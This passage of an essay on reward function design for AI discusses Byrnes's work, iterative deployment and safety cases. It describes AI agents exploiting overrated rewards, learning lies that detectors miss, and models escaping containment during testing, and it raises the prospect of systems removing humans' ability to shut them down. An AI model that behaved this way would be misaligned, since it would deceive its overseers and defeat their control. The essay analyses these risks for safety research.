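Street lamps also mislead turtle hatchlings, which had no part in making them, whereas people invented ice cream themselves because they liked sweetness. An agent that can invent new options will tend to look for those that score highest under its reward, and these may be the ones that the reward overrates most. This part of Ev's story bears most directly on capable AI systems.

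The story is a thought experiment, and it can make Ev's design sound worse than it was. There are now more than eight billion people, so by number of descendants her humans have done very well so far. They still avoid injury and eat when they are hungry. But she couldn't predict in any detail how they would live.

### Research on reward functions

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a short pitch from December 2025, Byrnes argues that researchers neglect the choice of reward. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning, he says, typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance among neuroscientists interested in AI, who study how the brain learns from rewards much more than they study the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks the rewards mainly come from. Yet a tiny change to the reward can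 reverse what an agent does. A program like AlphaZero would become very good at losing a board game if it got +1 for losing and −1 for winning.

One of his examples shows why larger weights may not make a reward safe. A program can only subtract points for lies that it detects, so a penalty for lying is really a penalty for being caught. Suppose a lie gains an agent 2 points, the penalty is 10 and the program catches half of all lies. The agent then loses 5 points per lie on average, so it does better by being honest. If it learns to tell lies that the program catches only one time in ten, the average loss falls to 1 point and lying scores higher. Raising the penalty to 100 makes honesty score higher again, but only until the agent finds lies that the program catches one time in a hundred, and no penalty can deter lies that nobody can detect.

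A person can feel bad at the thought of a friend suffering far away, even when nobody is watching. Byrnes suspects that human compassion works this way because the brain's reward system responds to what a person is thinking as well as to what they see and do. He suspects that rewards for AI might similarly need to depend on the system's internal state. He describes his account of the brain as hypotheses that need much more experimental data.

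Byrnes accepts a large role for trial and error in choosing the numbers themselves. People differ in the strength of their inborn drives, and those at either extreme often have serious psychological problems. He says he wouldn't know how to start guessing the happy medium without data. But he thinks a search is useless if it covers the wrong rewards. If a reward function has 100 adjustable numbers and every setting leads to dangerous behaviour, even the best search method will pick a dangerous one. Researchers would first have to use theory to find a form of reward with some good settings, and could then use trials to look for those settings. He warns that the trials would be terrifyingly hard to design, because an AI system might learn compassion for the other AI systems in its test environment and remain indifferent to people.

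This division of labour fits the arithmetic of wrong weights, in which getting the form of the reward roughly right often mattered more than getting the weights exactly right. Byrnes says that nobody knows the right form, and that proving no such reward exists would also be useful. His best evidence that one could exist is that human drives sometimes lead to compassion and respect for norms. This is weak evidence that such a reward would be reliable, since for most of history people who lived alongside slaves saw little wrong with slavery.

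### Correction while it is still possible

Most AI companies would reply that they don't have to get everything right at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues for iterative deployment, in which a developer gives a system limited access, monitors it, fixes what goes wrong and only then expands access. OpenAI did this with a model that works on its own for long periods. It saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, paused access and built new tests based on that behaviour. When it replayed some of the earlier situations with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity.

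This is good evidence that developers can correct errors they hadn't predicted. OpenAI also accepts one of Yudkowsky's premises, that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, but they disagree about how much protection monitoring provides. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compares the problem to steering a vehicle, which is lost if it drifts off course faster than anyone can notice and correct it. If a delivery robot's objective puts too little weight on keeping parcels intact, the robot starts breaking them in its first week, and the company can raise the weight before it has lost much money. But if a wrong weight matters only once a system has some new ability, as happened abruptly in Pan and colleagues' larger networks, there is no drift to notice beforehand.

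Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has argued that people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before any attempt that has to succeed. Yudkowsky agrees that they can learn something but doubts they will learn enough. Another of his readers says this is a quantitative disagreement about how much carries over from one situation to the other, which the essay's historical analogies can't settle. For reward weights, the missing tests across model sizes would provide some evidence.

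Iterative deployment is therefore a sound way to set the weights of a system that people can monitor and switch off. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky because it relies on people remaining able to switch the system off, and he argues that a mistake could take away that ability.

### Evolution as a model of training

The AI researcher Quintin Pope and others object that evolution is a poor model of how developers train AI. Evolution selects genes, which build a brain with certain drives and a way of learning, and the person then acquires values over a lifetime that evolution can't supervise. Developers, by contrast, adjust the parameters that produce a model's behaviour, and they can do so many times during training. On this view, the invention of birth control is weak evidence about whether a trained model will keep the goals its developers wanted.

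The objection is a good reason not to draw conclusions about AI training from evolution alone. It doesn't remove the problem that Ev faced, because Byrnes wrote Ev's story to answer it. Ev stands for the programmers and a human lifetime stands for training, so Byrnes is comparing two learners, each with a reward function that somebody designed. The parallel is closest for an AI system that keeps learning and inventing things after its developers stop supervising it, and weaker for one that they continue to check and retrain.

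Christiano prefers a comparison with selective breeding to one with unsupervised evolution. He thinks that if careful people bred humans for friendliness as well as ability, and kept checking the result, the process would plausibly keep working until far beyond current human abilities. This is a fair alternative, but it assumes that the breeders can still recognise friendliness in people much cleverer than themselves. If they can't, they will select for whatever looks friendly to them.

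### Values learned from other sources

A system's values may not need to come from a fixed reward. A language model first learns to imitate a vast amount of human writing, which contains a great deal of moral reasoning. One reader of Byrnes's pitch argues that this stage gives a model many possible ways of behaving and that reinforcement learning then selects among them. The reward for reinforcement learning can come from another language model that interprets written principles, so the developers don't have to write a formula with a weight for each virtue.

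Byrnes largely accepts this for current language models. He thinks they are basically fine as people use them today, and that this is mainly because they imitate people. He expects future systems to rely more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation. If he is right, the reward will matter more as systems become more capable, but if imitation keeps its influence, errors in the reward will do less harm than his argument implies.

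Learned values can also overrule a reward. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking them would be very rewarding. A designer might hope that an AI system would resist the faults in its reward in the same way, but a system that overrules its reward is harder to predict.

Designers tend to need weights even without a reward formula. Byrnes has sketched an agent that judges how well each plan fits two descriptions, one of the task ("there will ultimately be lots of paperclips") and one of a safeguard ("the humans will remain in control"), and then combines the two judgements, for example as a weighted average. Somebody still has to decide how much control the humans may lose for more paperclips. A strict limit on that loss would avoid the trade-off, but the designer would then have to say how much control is enough. Written principles raise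 the same difficulty when two of them conflict and the model has to prioritise one.

### Safety cases for training runs

A trial can do harm even when everyone survives and can learn from it. The 343 training runs used to find three penalties were harmless because they took place in a simulation. If each run had had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident, the search would have had a 29% chance of causing at least one. Adjusting the weights within a single run would have cut the risk to 0.1%, assuming that run was no more dangerous than the others. So when trials are dangerous, any calculation that rules out bad weights beforehand makes the search safer as well as shorter.

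During 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing got around the limits meant to contain them and affected systems outside the company. In August, OpenAI said the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. The smaller runs are a form of calibration and, as with any calibration, their results may not hold at full size.

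Other industries use safety cases to justify a decision before anyone acts on it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). OpenAI called this an aspiration and said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which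 slowed its releases.

A safety case for a reward function could draw on both calculation and trials. For the delivery robot, the company could show from the ranges of the rewards that no gain in speed can outweigh hitting a pedestrian. It could calculate the accident rate below which driving earns more reward on average than staying parked, and report how the robot's behaviour changed in simulation when each weight was doubled or halved. It would also have to explain who can stop the robot and how quickly. The company would find it hardest to justify expecting the robot to behave on real streets as it did in simulation. For a system with abilities that no earlier one had, the developer may have very little basis for such an expectation.
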